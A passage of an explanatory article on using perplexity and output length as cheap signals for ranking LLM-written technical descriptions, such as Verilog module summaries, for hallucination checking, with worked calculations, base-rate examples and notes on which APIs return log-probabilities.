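# Perplexity and Output Length as Signals of Hallucination in Technical Descriptions Written by Language Models

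## Technical descriptions, hallucination and the case for cheap signals

A technical description states, in anything from a sentence to a few paragraphs, what a technical thing is, does or requires. Its subject may be a code module, a circuit, a network protocol or a software vulnerability. Large language models, which generate text from patterns learned in huge collections of writing, now produce such descriptions in bulk. Some of what they write is false but reads as smoothly as the rest. Perplexity and output length are two numbers that help people decide which descriptions to check first. Perplexity measures how improbable a text was, on average, under a model's own probabilities. Output length is the number of tokens in the text. Tokens are the units, often parts of words, that a model processes and generates.

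In a typical case, a team has a model write five thousand descriptions of components over a weekend. The team has no correct versions to compare them with, since it wouldn't need the model's descriptions if it did. An engineer needs several minutes per description to check each statement against the source, and the budget covers perhaps three hundred descriptions, so someone has to choose which ones to check.

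In chip design, for example, several public datasets pair thousands of circuits, written in the hardware language Verilog, with descriptions by language models. Most of the datasets' makers never checked the descriptions against the code. *VeriLadder* (Rajabi, Yang and Patnaik, 2026) checked one dataset in which GPT-3.5, an older model, had written both. A second model rebuilt each circuit from its description alone, and a formal equivalence checker, a tool that proves whether two circuits behave identically, compared the rebuilt circuit with the original. Only 26.1% of the designs matched. Some of the failures may not reflect false descriptions, because a rebuild also fails when the description is vague or the second model makes a mistake. But after other model agents rewrote the descriptions, the share that matched rose to 78.2%, which indicates that the original descriptions caused most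 of the failures.

A checker like that exists for circuits, but people mostly have to check prose about a protocol or a vulnerability by reading it. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports the same problem with summaries of book chapters. Manual verification was too expensive, so the paper used perplexity as an automatic estimate of coherence and fluency. Coherent, fluent text can still be false, so an automatic measure is useful here only if it also carries some information about truth.

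### Two senses of hallucination

Researchers call this kind of error hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines it as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis. This definition covers two faults that *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates. A description has a factuality error when it is false about the world, and a faithfulness error when the source it is supposed to describe does not support it.

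A description can be factually correct without being faithful to its source, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model receives the source file of a counter circuit and adds that engineers often use such counters to divide clock frequencies. This is true, but the information isn't in the file, so a strict grader would mark it as unfaithful. Suppose instead that the model receives only the comment at the top of the file, which is out of date and gives the wrong reset value. A description that repeats the comment is faithful to the input but false.

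Papers define the common labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as one that adds something the source cannot confirm. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Agnimo, Korba and colleagues call anything the supplied context does not support intrinsic, and reserve extrinsic for claims unsupported by what the model should have learned in training. An invented feature that the source never mentions is therefore extrinsic in the survey but intrinsic in the experiment. Anyone comparing detection scores across papers has to check which definition the graders used.

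Errors also differ in size and shape. Here is an invented description, which we can take to be correct:

> The module `edge_count` is an 8-bit counter. It loads 0 on reset. It adds one on each rising edge of `sig_in` and raises `wrap` for one clock cycle when it passes from 255 to 0.

Changing the reset value to 1 makes the text false by a single token. The length stays the same, every other statement remains true, and the error can be found only by checking one line of the source code. If the description names a signal `sig_clk` that doesn't exist, a text search of the file finds the mistake immediately, but the search doesn't help if `sig_clk` exists and does something else. Inventing a function, for example by adding the sentence "It also ignores pulses shorter than four clock cycles", lengthens the description by a dozen or so tokens, each a natural continuation of the last. To refute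 that sentence, the engineer has to read the whole module and establish that the function is absent.

Even small errors in a technical description can be harmful. For example, an engineer who builds from a description with the wrong reset value gets a different circuit. Rajabi and colleagues deliberately produced 8,397 variants of this type, each differing from its original in exactly one behavior, as training examples to teach a model which details matter.

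Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025), in *SciHallu*, sort errors in scientific prose by whether they affect a token, a sentence or a paragraph, and argue that jargon and dense facts make these errors harder to detect than those in general writing. They produced their false paragraphs by instructing GPT-4o-mini to alter real passages. When choosing among five candidate versions, they favoured low perplexity in the false paragraphs as well as the true ones. These errors may not resemble the ones a model makes without being told to, but they do show that a false technical paragraph can be fluent.

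### How a model writes, and why ignorance might show

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software running the model picks one token, usually a likely one, and appends it to the text. The text ends when the software picks a special stop token, so its length also depends on these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text.

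Suppose a model describing a module has written "On reset it loads the value" and is choosing the next word. With the source file in the prompt, it might give "0" a probability of 0.97. Without the file, and with a module that never appeared in its training data, it might give "0" a probability of 0.5 and "1" a probability of 0.2, and spread the rest over other numbers. The finished sentence sounds equally confident in both cases, because the model writes a number either way and the reader never sees the probabilities.

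The models that write technical descriptions have been instruction-tuned. Developers first train a model on large bodies of text, then train it further on examples of instructions with suitable responses, so that it does what a user asks instead of merely continuing the text. The second stage can add errors of its own. For *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), expert evaluators examined 1,000 randomly chosen hallucinated phrases from tuned models and traced an average of 87% to the tuning data. One response had taken its content from a training example about a related concept. This complicates any method based on probabilities, since a phrase carried over from training could plausibly be both wrong and highly probable.

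The use of perplexity to detect hallucination rests on the hypothesis that missing knowledge spreads a model's probability over more tokens. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) explain that the context leaves only a few plausible next tokens when the training data supports a statement well, but many when support is weak. The chosen token then tends to have a lower probability, which raises perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a slightly different reason, that hallucinated content often departs from the statistical patterns of the training data. Under either explanation, probability may also spread for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as when two wordings are both correct.

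Length could signal hallucination because a model without an answer may keep writing. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions whose correct answers had at most three words, and told them to be as concise as possible. Responses longer than three tokens contained less of the correct answer, by about 12 percentage points on average. First-token probabilities were flatter in uncertain responses than in confident ones, with no informative token standing out. In the uncertain cases, models opened with something safe, such as a repetition of the question, and often had to keep writing to complete the sentence grammatically. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also finds that wrong answers are longer, and suggests that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent and that early mistakes lead to further ones.

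The pattern did not always hold even in that experiment, since Claude 3 Haiku did about nine points better on one dataset when it was wordy. A three-word answer is also very different from a paragraph about a circuit, which may be long simply because the circuit has many ports.

Length works best as a signal when the right length is roughly known. *Towards Robust Instruction Tuning on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model, when asked to rephrase a seven-word instruction to describe an image, returned 78 words about a serene lake and its surrounding trees, although it had no image. Discarding extremely long outputs was a sensible filter for that task. But when a model describes a component that nobody has described before, the right length is unknown.

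Both signals take little computation. Checking a model's answer by generating several more and comparing them takes at least five passes through the model, by Villani and colleagues' count. Perplexity takes one pass, or none if the probabilities were saved while the model was writing, and counting tokens requires only the text.

### Flags, base rates and scores

Flagging a description means marking it for checking because its perplexity or length exceeds some cut-off. A flagged description may not contain a hallucination, and judging how useful the flags are requires a few counts. In the invented batch below, the team flags 300 of its 5,000 descriptions. The table also shows how many descriptions contain a hallucination, which the team would not know in practice.

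| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 310 | 4,390 | 4,700 |
| Total | 400 | 4,600 | 5,000 |

The base rate is the share of all descriptions that contain a hallucination, here 400 out of 5,000, or 8%. Precision is the share of flagged descriptions that are false, here 90 out of 300, or 30%. Recall is the share of false descriptions that are flagged, here 90 out of 400, or 22.5%. Three hundred descriptions picked at random would contain about 24 false ones, so engineers find nearly four times as many per hour by checking the flagged descriptions instead. However, the other 310 false descriptions are not flagged, so nobody checks them.

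Precision changes with the base rate of false descriptions, even when the signal stays the same. The flags above mark 22.5% of the false descriptions and about 4.6% of the true ones. At those rates, precision is about 5% in a batch where 1% of descriptions are false and 68% in one where 30% are false. A precision figure from another batch is therefore hard to interpret without that batch's base rate.

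The base rate in turn depends on what the graders count. In RAGTruth, a collection of human-annotated model responses that Agnimo and colleagues use, a whole response counts as a hallucination if it contains one unsupported span, so longer responses have more chances to fail. If each sentence had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 6% of three-sentence descriptions would contain an error, and about 22% of twelve-sentence ones. Length would then predict hallucination even if the model never padded its descriptions.

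AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a signal separates false descriptions from true ones without fixing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false description scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that true descriptions tend to score higher. Because AUROC compares one false description with one true one, it does not depend on the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing signals, but it is a poor guide to how many flagged descriptions will be false.

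### Where the perplexity baseline came from

Speech-recognition researchers introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure how hard a recognition task was, because vocabulary size was misleading. A task with a perplexity of 20 is about as hard as choosing among 20 equally likely words at each step. Perplexity later became the standard score for language models, with lower values meaning better prediction.

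*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) is usually credited with the use of perplexity as a baseline for catching unreliable output, meaning the simple method that a new detector has to beat. The paper examined whether perplexity could be used to detect inputs unlike the training data and to decide when to withhold a poor output. One of its models, trained to summarize BBC news, commonly failed on CNN articles by returning "All images are copyrighted" as the summary.

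Perplexity did badly at separating unfamiliar articles from familiar ones when the two were similar. Its AUROC for telling CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones was 0.424, worse than chance, because the unfamiliar articles tended to get the lower perplexity. It reached 0.909 for Reddit stories, which look nothing like news. Low perplexity was weakly associated with higher human ratings for BBC summaries, with a rank correlation of 0.256, where 1 is perfect agreement. For summaries of chat dialogues the correlation fell to 0.068. Ren and colleagues concluded that perplexity is a reasonable guide on familiar material but unreliable elsewhere, and they got better results by combining it with a measure of how unfamiliar the material was. Descriptions of obscure or proprietary components may well be unfamiliar enough to make perplexity unreliable.

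The raters in that study judged the quality of summaries, which covers more than factual accuracy. Later work applied the baseline to hallucination itself, and it is still used. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own detector with six baselines, including perplexity, to test whether unsupported answers are also less probable text.

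## Computing the perplexity of each description

The perplexity of a description depends on the probabilities of the tokens it actually contains. Suppose a description has N tokens. The model gives the first one probability p₁ after processing the prompt, the second one p₂ after processing the prompt and the first token, and so on. Then

> perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Each −ln p is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of one token. It is 0 when the token's probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) leaves out the exponential and uses the mean NLL as its perplexity baseline. The exponential widens the gaps between high values but doesn't change the order of the descriptions, so both measures give the same ranking.

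Take the phrase "loads 0 on reset." and suppose that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, makes five tokens of it.

| Token | Probability | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| loads | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.030 |
| on | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| reset | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The NLLs add up to about 1.10, so their mean is 0.22 and the perplexity is exp(0.22), or 1.25. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.25 equally likely tokens. More than half of the total NLL comes from "loads", which is correct, but the model could equally well have written "takes" or "returns to".

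Without the source file in the prompt, "0" might have a probability of only 0.5, and the perplexity of the same phrase would be 1.42. If the software had then picked "1", at a probability of 0.2, the perplexity would be 1.71.

### From log-probabilities to one row per description

Software that runs language models usually reports ln p, the log-probability, for each token, so most of the work is bookkeeping.

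1. While the model writes, save the ID and log-probability of every token, along with the prompt, the exact model version, the sampling settings and the reason the text ended. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the manual for a Chinese company's hosted models, lists "length" as the reason when a text hits the token limit. Such a description is incomplete, and its token count says little.
2. Keep only the tokens of the final description. Remove the markers that open and close the model's turn, the stop token, any hidden reasoning and any heading that the prompt dictated.
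3. Reverse the signs to get NLLs, and look for missing values and placeholders.
4. Take the mean and exponentiate it.
5. Write one row with the description's identifier, token count, mean NLL, perplexity and largest single NLL, and the token that had it.

If nobody saved the log-probabilities, a second pass through the model can recover them. The team gives the model the original prompt followed by the finished description and reads the log-probability of each description token. vLLM, an open-source program for running models on one's own hardware, can return these values. Supplying the saved token IDs is safer than supplying the text, because the tokenizer may split the text differently the second time.

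The same program should also score every description in the batch. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a developer scored the same tokens with two common programs and got values that differed by up to about 1%. Even a difference that small could change the order of descriptions that have similar perplexities.

The clean-up in step 2 matters most for short descriptions. Template markers have probabilities close to 1, so they add almost nothing to the total NLL but increase the number of tokens. Adding five of them to a 20-token description would lower its perplexity from 1.52 to 1.40, while the perplexity of a 300-token description would hardly change. The stop token is different because its probability reflects whether the text should end there, which has little to do with whether the text is true.

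Including prompt tokens would distort the perplexity more. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that, across a large collection of instruction examples, untuned models gave prompts a lower average log-probability than responses, and instruction tuning lowered the prompts' average further. If a team averaged over a 2,000-token source file as well as its 60-token description, the result would mostly measure how predictable the file was.

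Many current models write hidden reasoning before their answer, which can lower the description's perplexity in a way that clean-up can't correct. Suppose a model's reasoning goes back and forth between reset values of 0 and 1, then settles on 1. When the model writes the description, "1" is already in its context and gets a probability close to 100%. The description then has a low perplexity because the uncertainty is in the reasoning tokens, which the team removed or never received.

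### Which model scores the text, and with what prompt

The model that scores a description may be the one that wrote it or a separate one. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) uses the term self-perplexity when one model does both. The main argument for self-perplexity is that the signal is supposed to reflect gaps in the writing model's knowledge, so it should be computed from that model's own probabilities.

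A separate scoring model is the only option when the writing model's probabilities are unavailable. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to measure whether rewriting makes prose more uniform. It scored personal narratives before and after three commercial models rewrote them. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-2 was suitable because it was independent of all three writing models.

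The three writers worked from the same originals, yet their scores differed by up to four points, presumably because of style. If two models had written a batch of technical descriptions, a separate scorer might therefore partly sort the batch by author rather than by hallucination. A weak scorer also assigns low probability to correct facts that were absent from its training data, so a strong writer's most specialized true statements could receive some of the highest perplexities. A more knowledgeable scorer would make this mistake less often, and might assign low probability to a false statement that the writer model rated as likely.

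The prompt affects perplexity at least as much as the choice of model does. Detection research normally includes the prompt. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, defines the probability of an output given the input, as Chatterjee and colleagues do. If the prompt contains the source file, the model can copy the name `edge_count`, so the name is easy to predict. Without the file, the first appearance of the name might have an NLL of 10 or more, and the perplexity would mainly reflect how many unusual names the description contains.

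Leaving out part of the prompt could help in one case, when the file's opening comment gives an out-of-date reset value. The comment makes the false value highly probable, and a scorer given only the code would be more likely to assign that value a low probability. This works only if the scorer has another basis for judging the value, which for a proprietary component can only be the code.

### Raw probabilities and the top few

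Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before the software picks a token. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the software picks the second token, its NLL is 1.20 under the raw probabilities and 1.63 under the altered ones. Top-k and top-p sampling discard unlikely tokens before the pick. When only one token survives, its altered probability is 1 and its NLL is 0, however low its raw probability was. As the temperature approaches 0, the perplexity of every description under the altered probabilities approaches 1.

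Raw probabilities are the better choice because they put descriptions written at different temperatures on one scale, although a higher temperature still makes the software pick improbable tokens more often. vLLM returns raw probabilities by default and has a setting that switches to values computed after temperature and the other adjustments. Anyone using a different program should check which kind it returns, since both look plausible.

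Perplexity needs only the probability of the chosen token at each step, which makes it more practical to compute than entropy, a related measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy needs the whole distribution over perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, and most hosted services return at most a short list of alternatives. Even the chosen token's probability is sometimes unavailable, however. DeepSeek returns its true log-probability only if the token was among the 20 most likely, and otherwise returns a placeholder of −9999.0. A single placeholder in a 100-token description raises the mean NLL to about 100 and the perplexity to about 3 × 10⁴³.

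Deleting the placeholder would also be a mistake, because it marks the most surprising token in the text. If the team requested the 20 alternatives, it can put an upper limit on the chosen token's probability, which can't exceed either the probability of the twentieth alternative or the total probability left over by the 20. The negative log of the smaller number is the minimum NLL for that token. The team can use this value instead of the placeholder and should note the substitution in the row.

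### Which hosted models return log-probabilities

As of November 2026, many of the strongest hosted models do not return log-probabilities. The table is based on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* and *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the DeepSeek manual, and a reply on Google's developer forum.

| Model | Log-probabilities of chosen tokens |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
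| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because users can't switch reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude models, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No; the field is always empty |
| Gemini 3 series | No |
| DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes, with up to 20 alternatives |
| Open-weight models on one's own hardware | Yes |

Some older OpenAI models can still be used to compute perplexity. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced server errors when developers requested two or more alternatives per token, but perplexity doesn't need the alternatives.

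Access can also disappear mid-project. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later found that requests for log-probabilities from preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 had suddenly stopped working. J_Kvt asked Google whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that the 3.X models deliberately no longer return them. A team that wants perplexities should save the log-probabilities as it generates the descriptions, because they may not be available later.

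If the model that writes the descriptions doesn't return token log probabilities, a team has to score the descriptions with an open-weight model or have a different model write them. Some models return log probabilities when reasoning is turned off, but this may make the descriptions less accurate, which is a serious drawback when the goal is to find errors.

### One wrong token in a long description

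Because perplexity depends on the average NLL per token, a single error raises it less in a longer text. If every correct token has an NLL of 0.2, a description without errors has a perplexity of exp(0.2), or 1.22, at any length. If one token is instead a wrong value with probability 0.01, that token has an NLL of 4.6. In a 20-token description, the mean NLL rises to (19 × 0.2 + 4.6) / 20 = 0.42, and the perplexity to about 1.52. In a 100-token description, the mean is 0.244 and the perplexity about 1.28. At 300 tokens, the perplexity is 1.24.

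Ordinary variation in wording can hide a difference of that size. A correct 100-token description might have an average NLL of 0.25 per token because its sentences could have been worded in several ways. Its perplexity would be 1.284, higher than the 1.276 of the description with the wrong value, so the engineer would check the correct description first.

The example also favors perplexity as a signal, because it assumes that the model gave the wrong value a probability of only 0.01. At a probability of 0.2, as with the model without the source file, the wrong value raises the perplexity of a 100-token description from 1.22 to 1.24.

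This is why step 5 records the largest single NLL. In the example, it is 4.6 whether the description has 20 tokens or 300. However, a longer text is more likely to contain an improbable but correct token, such as an unusual name, which can raise this value.

### Longer texts get lower perplexities

Length affects perplexity even when a text contains no errors. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Perplexity*, tested five open-weight models from the Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 families on C4, a large collection of web text, using inputs of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. They computed perplexity in two ways. One was to average over the whole sequence at once. The other was to cut the text into windows of 1,024 tokens and average the losses of the windows. These are the whole-sequence results for three of the models:

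| Tokens | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.81 | 13.07 | 10.06 |
| 2,048 | 12.94 | 12.23 | 9.44 |
| 4,096 | 12.08 | 11.22 | 8.71 |
| 8,192 | 11.24 | 10.31 | 8.05 |

Perplexity fell by 18% to 21% in all five models as length increased. With fixed windows it did not change, staying at 13.05 for Qwen2.5-3B at every length. This suggests that the decline occurs because later tokens in a long sequence have more text before them, which makes them easier to predict. The larger of the two Llama models unexpectedly had the higher perplexity at every length, so the labels may have been switched, but the trend with length is the same in both.

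Technical descriptions are far shorter than 1,024 tokens, and another experiment comes closer to their length. When Cheng and colleagues enlarged the window from 16 tokens to 1,024, perplexity fell by 57% to 62%. The effect on descriptions is probably smaller, because the prompt already supplies context for the first token. The study also used web pages, so its percentages are not suitable for correcting the perplexity of descriptions.

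*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) gives more direct evidence about text that models write themselves. It measures the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which estimates how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step. In most of the tasks, the branching factor fell smoothly as the output grew. Yang, Li and Holtzman then replaced part of a model's output with different text, and concluded that the decline comes largely from the model conditioning on its own output, whatever the task. Unexpected text could temporarily reverse the decline.

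Some tokens in a long description are also very easy to predict. *LBR* (2026), which studies language models that recommend products, reports that averaging over length treats all tokens as equally informative, although longer product names often contain a higher share of easily predicted tokens. The same is probably true of identifiers in technical prose. Once a model has written the first part of a long signal name, the remaining parts have probabilities near 1, so a description that repeats the name ten times contains dozens of tokens with almost no NLL.

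Perplexity is also noisier for short descriptions. Yang and colleagues found that the spread of the mean NLL shrinks quickly as outputs get longer, as expected of an average. A list sorted by perplexity is therefore likely to have many short descriptions at the top, some only because they contain one or two unusual tokens. Comparing each description with others of similar length reduces this problem.

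### What instruction tuning does to the probabilities

The models that write technical descriptions concentrate their probability on fewer tokens than the untuned base models they come from. Yang and colleagues found that tuning cut the branching factor of Llama-2 and Llama-3 models by a factor of two to five overall. The drop could be larger at the start of an output, for example from 12 to 1.2. Since the mean NLL of a long sampled text comes close to its average entropy, a tuned model's self-perplexity will usually be low as well. The differences between descriptions then lie in the second decimal place, as in the examples above, and rounding the scores to one decimal place would hide them.

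Instruction tuning mostly changes what a model writes, steering it toward phrasings to which it assigns high probability, and has much less effect on its predictions of other people's text. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Llama and Gemma models assigned almost the same probabilities to fixed responses written by someone else before and after tuning. Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on their finding that a short opening in the style of a tuned model also lowered a base model's branching factor. A tuned model's low perplexity on its own descriptions therefore partly reflects a settled style.

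Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs, further concentrates probability on fewer outputs. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of the first generated token fell steadily during this stage, mainly on examples that earned high rewards, and that the outputs became more alike. If the reward favours answers that sound complete and confident, high probability could reflect that preference as well as knowledge.

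Tuned models also seem to be worse than base models at expressing uncertainty through their probabilities, even when the prompt states the correct odds. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce outputs according to a given distribution, then measured the distance between the requested and actual distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The base models were unreliable, but their tuned versions were further off, by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. Training the Qwen base model on trillions more tokens of ordinary material did no harm, so the decline seems to come from instruction tuning rather than from additional training as such.

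Sampling on request is a narrower task than describing a circuit. Still, suppose a model has seen many similar modules, about 60% of which reset to 0. Without the source file, a well-calibrated model would give "0" a probability near 0.6. A tuned model might give it 0.95, and the description would have a low perplexity whether or not this module resets to 0.

A base model's probabilities are more spread out, which could make it a better scorer, but it would also give low probabilities to the tuned model's habitual phrasing. The noise this adds could outweigh the benefit of the wider range. A team can find out which model works better for its own batch by scoring a few hundred checked descriptions with both.

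### Scores from different models

If one model's description has a perplexity of 1.3 and another's has 1.6, the second description is not necessarily more doubtful, because a difference in tokenizers alone can produce such a gap. Suppose two models give the same description the same total probability, with a total NLL of 12. If the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 60 tokens, the perplexity is exp(12/60), or 1.22. If the second's splits it into 40, the perplexity is exp(12/40), or 1.35. Dividing the total NLL by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference, but not those caused by training data, architecture or tuning.

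*Ask a Local* (2025), a hallucination detector that compares several specialized models, addresses this by rescaling each model's perplexities for the words in the answer. It uses the mean and standard deviation of that model's perplexities for the words in the user's question, which is unlikely to contain hallucinations. It leaves out up to five of the question's first tokens, which often have high perplexity because they lack context.

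For technical descriptions, a team can take its reference values from the batch itself. If two models wrote or scored parts of the batch, the team can rank each part separately to avoid comparing raw scores between models. The same applies if a provider updates a model halfway through the weekend, so the saved data should include the exact model version. However, if one model hallucinates far more often than the other, checking the top 6% of each list will cover too few of that model's descriptions.

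## Measuring output length and finding out why some descriptions run long

Output length is the number of tokens left after the clean-up that precedes the perplexity calculation. The usage figures on a provider's bill are a poor substitute because they often include hidden reasoning, which may take 3,000 tokens for a 60-token description.

All the counts in a batch should come from one tokenizer, even if two models wrote the descriptions. Counting words also works, and it keeps long identifiers from inflating the result. A signal name such as `axi_wr_resp_err` is one word but may be six or more tokens.

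Descriptions cut off at the token limit show up as a spike in a histogram of lengths. If the limit is 512, and 40 of the 5,000 descriptions have exactly 512 tokens while only three have between 480 and 511, the 40 almost certainly hit the limit. This check is useful if nobody saved the reason each text ended. If the limit also covers hidden reasoning, descriptions are cut off at different lengths and there is no spike, so the team should also look for texts that end without a full stop. It's best to regenerate truncated descriptions with a higher limit before ranking the batch, since a 512-token fragment might have gone on for ten more tokens or for thousands.

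### Why a description runs long

| Cause | What the text looks like | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Complex subject | Many ports, states or modes, each covered once | Compare with the size of the source file |
| More claims | An ordinary subject, with details that similar descriptions leave out | Count the claims |
| Padding | Few facts, with restatements, vague phrases and general remarks | Try to shorten it without losing information |
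| Repetition | The same phrase again and again, usually up to the token limit | Count distinct tokens, or compress the text |
| Failure to stop | A complete description followed by something else, such as a second description | Look for the point where it could have ended |
| Drift off the task | Sentences about counters in general instead of this counter | Look for sentences that mention nothing in the source |

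Repetition is the easiest cause to detect. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sample ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. A few percent of the responses fell into a loop, and all of those ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens. Checking only whether a response had reached the limit separated looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly. Perplexity would be a poor way to detect loops, because a model that is in a loop assigns high probability to the repeated tokens. A looping description may therefore have one of the lowest perplexities in a set.

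Repetition can also be legitimate, for example in a description of 64 nearly identical registers. *LoopGuard* (2026) looks for loops in long outputs by checking whether fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct and whether lossless compression shrinks the text to about 12% of its size. These thresholds may miss a loop that starts late in a short text. If a description has 60 normal tokens and then repeats a five-token phrase eight times before reaching a 100-token limit, perhaps half of its tokens are distinct. *EMO* (2026) instead compares the rate of new tokens in recent windows of text with the rate in a baseline window. On a calibration set, this caught 97% of loops and stopped no normal responses. However, it started only after 4,000 tokens and would need shorter windows for descriptions.

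A repetition penalty makes tokens less likely once the model has used them. It can prevent some loops but may cause other faults. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a penalty of 1.15 did not affect code generation, but 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax when the penalty was 1.30. Descriptions have to repeat signal names exactly, so a strong penalty could plausibly lead a model to use wrong names.

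The models in Zhang and colleagues' study of short answers padded their responses by repeating the question, answering vaguely, listing several candidates, and adding unnecessary detail or formatting. One model, asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, answered "It is very large". Another, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit. A technical description might similarly state that a module "resets to an appropriate value", or that it supports "SPI, I2C and UART" when the source contains only one of these protocols. The vague phrase is useless but hardly false, whereas the list contains two errors. The share of verbose responses ranged from 14% to 74% across the 14 models.

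A model that fails to stop after a description often goes on to produce a different kind of text. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examined the completions with the highest NLLs and found mostly code, boilerplate, templates and stray text from the end of generation. One completion went from a notice about a football newsletter into JavaScript. Failure to stop can therefore raise perplexity as well as length, whereas a loop raises only length.

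### Descriptions that are suspiciously short

A very short description may be a refusal, a fragment, or an empty text from a model that used up its token limit on hidden reasoning. It may also be a stock phrase, like the copyright notice that Ren and colleagues' summarizer returned for news articles. Some short descriptions are so general that they would fit any module, such as "This module processes input signals and produces outputs." These contain few errors because they make few claims, but they don't explain what the specific module does.

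Some descriptions are short for good reason. In *DeepRTL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 described tens of thousands of Verilog modules. The prompt told it to finish with "It does not perform any logical functions" when a module only defined an interface or simple variables. That is a complete answer for such a module, but it would be an obvious error for a processor core, and a cut-off for long outputs would never catch it. The team should therefore also read a sample of the shortest descriptions, after setting aside exact duplicates, which are usually stock phrases.

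### More claims, more chances of an error

The earlier calculation for sentences also applies to claims. If each of n claims independently has probability p of being wrong, the description contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 2%, this is 9.6% for five claims and 33% for 20, although each claim is equally reliable in both cases.

Suppose that checking a claim takes one minute and that 2% of claims are wrong. In 20 minutes, an engineer can check one description with 20 claims or four with five claims each, and will find 0.4 errors on average either way. Checking the longest descriptions first therefore finds more false descriptions per description checked, but no more errors per hour. Length will look like a better signal if the team budgets for 300 descriptions than if it budgets for 100 hours.

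The team can find out whether long descriptions are really less reliable by dividing the number of errors by the number of claims. If 50 long descriptions contain 20 errors in 1,000 claims and 50 short ones contain five errors in 250, the error rate is 2% in both groups. Calculating this rate takes more work than marking each description true or false, because engineers have to split the text into claims and keep checking after they find the first error.

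### Whether errors breed more errors

The error rate per claim seems to rise with length, at least when a model writes from memory. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. An automatic checker compared each fact with Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google results. It found support for 94.5% of the facts in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in 500-word ones. For descriptions of things such as viruses, the supported share fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

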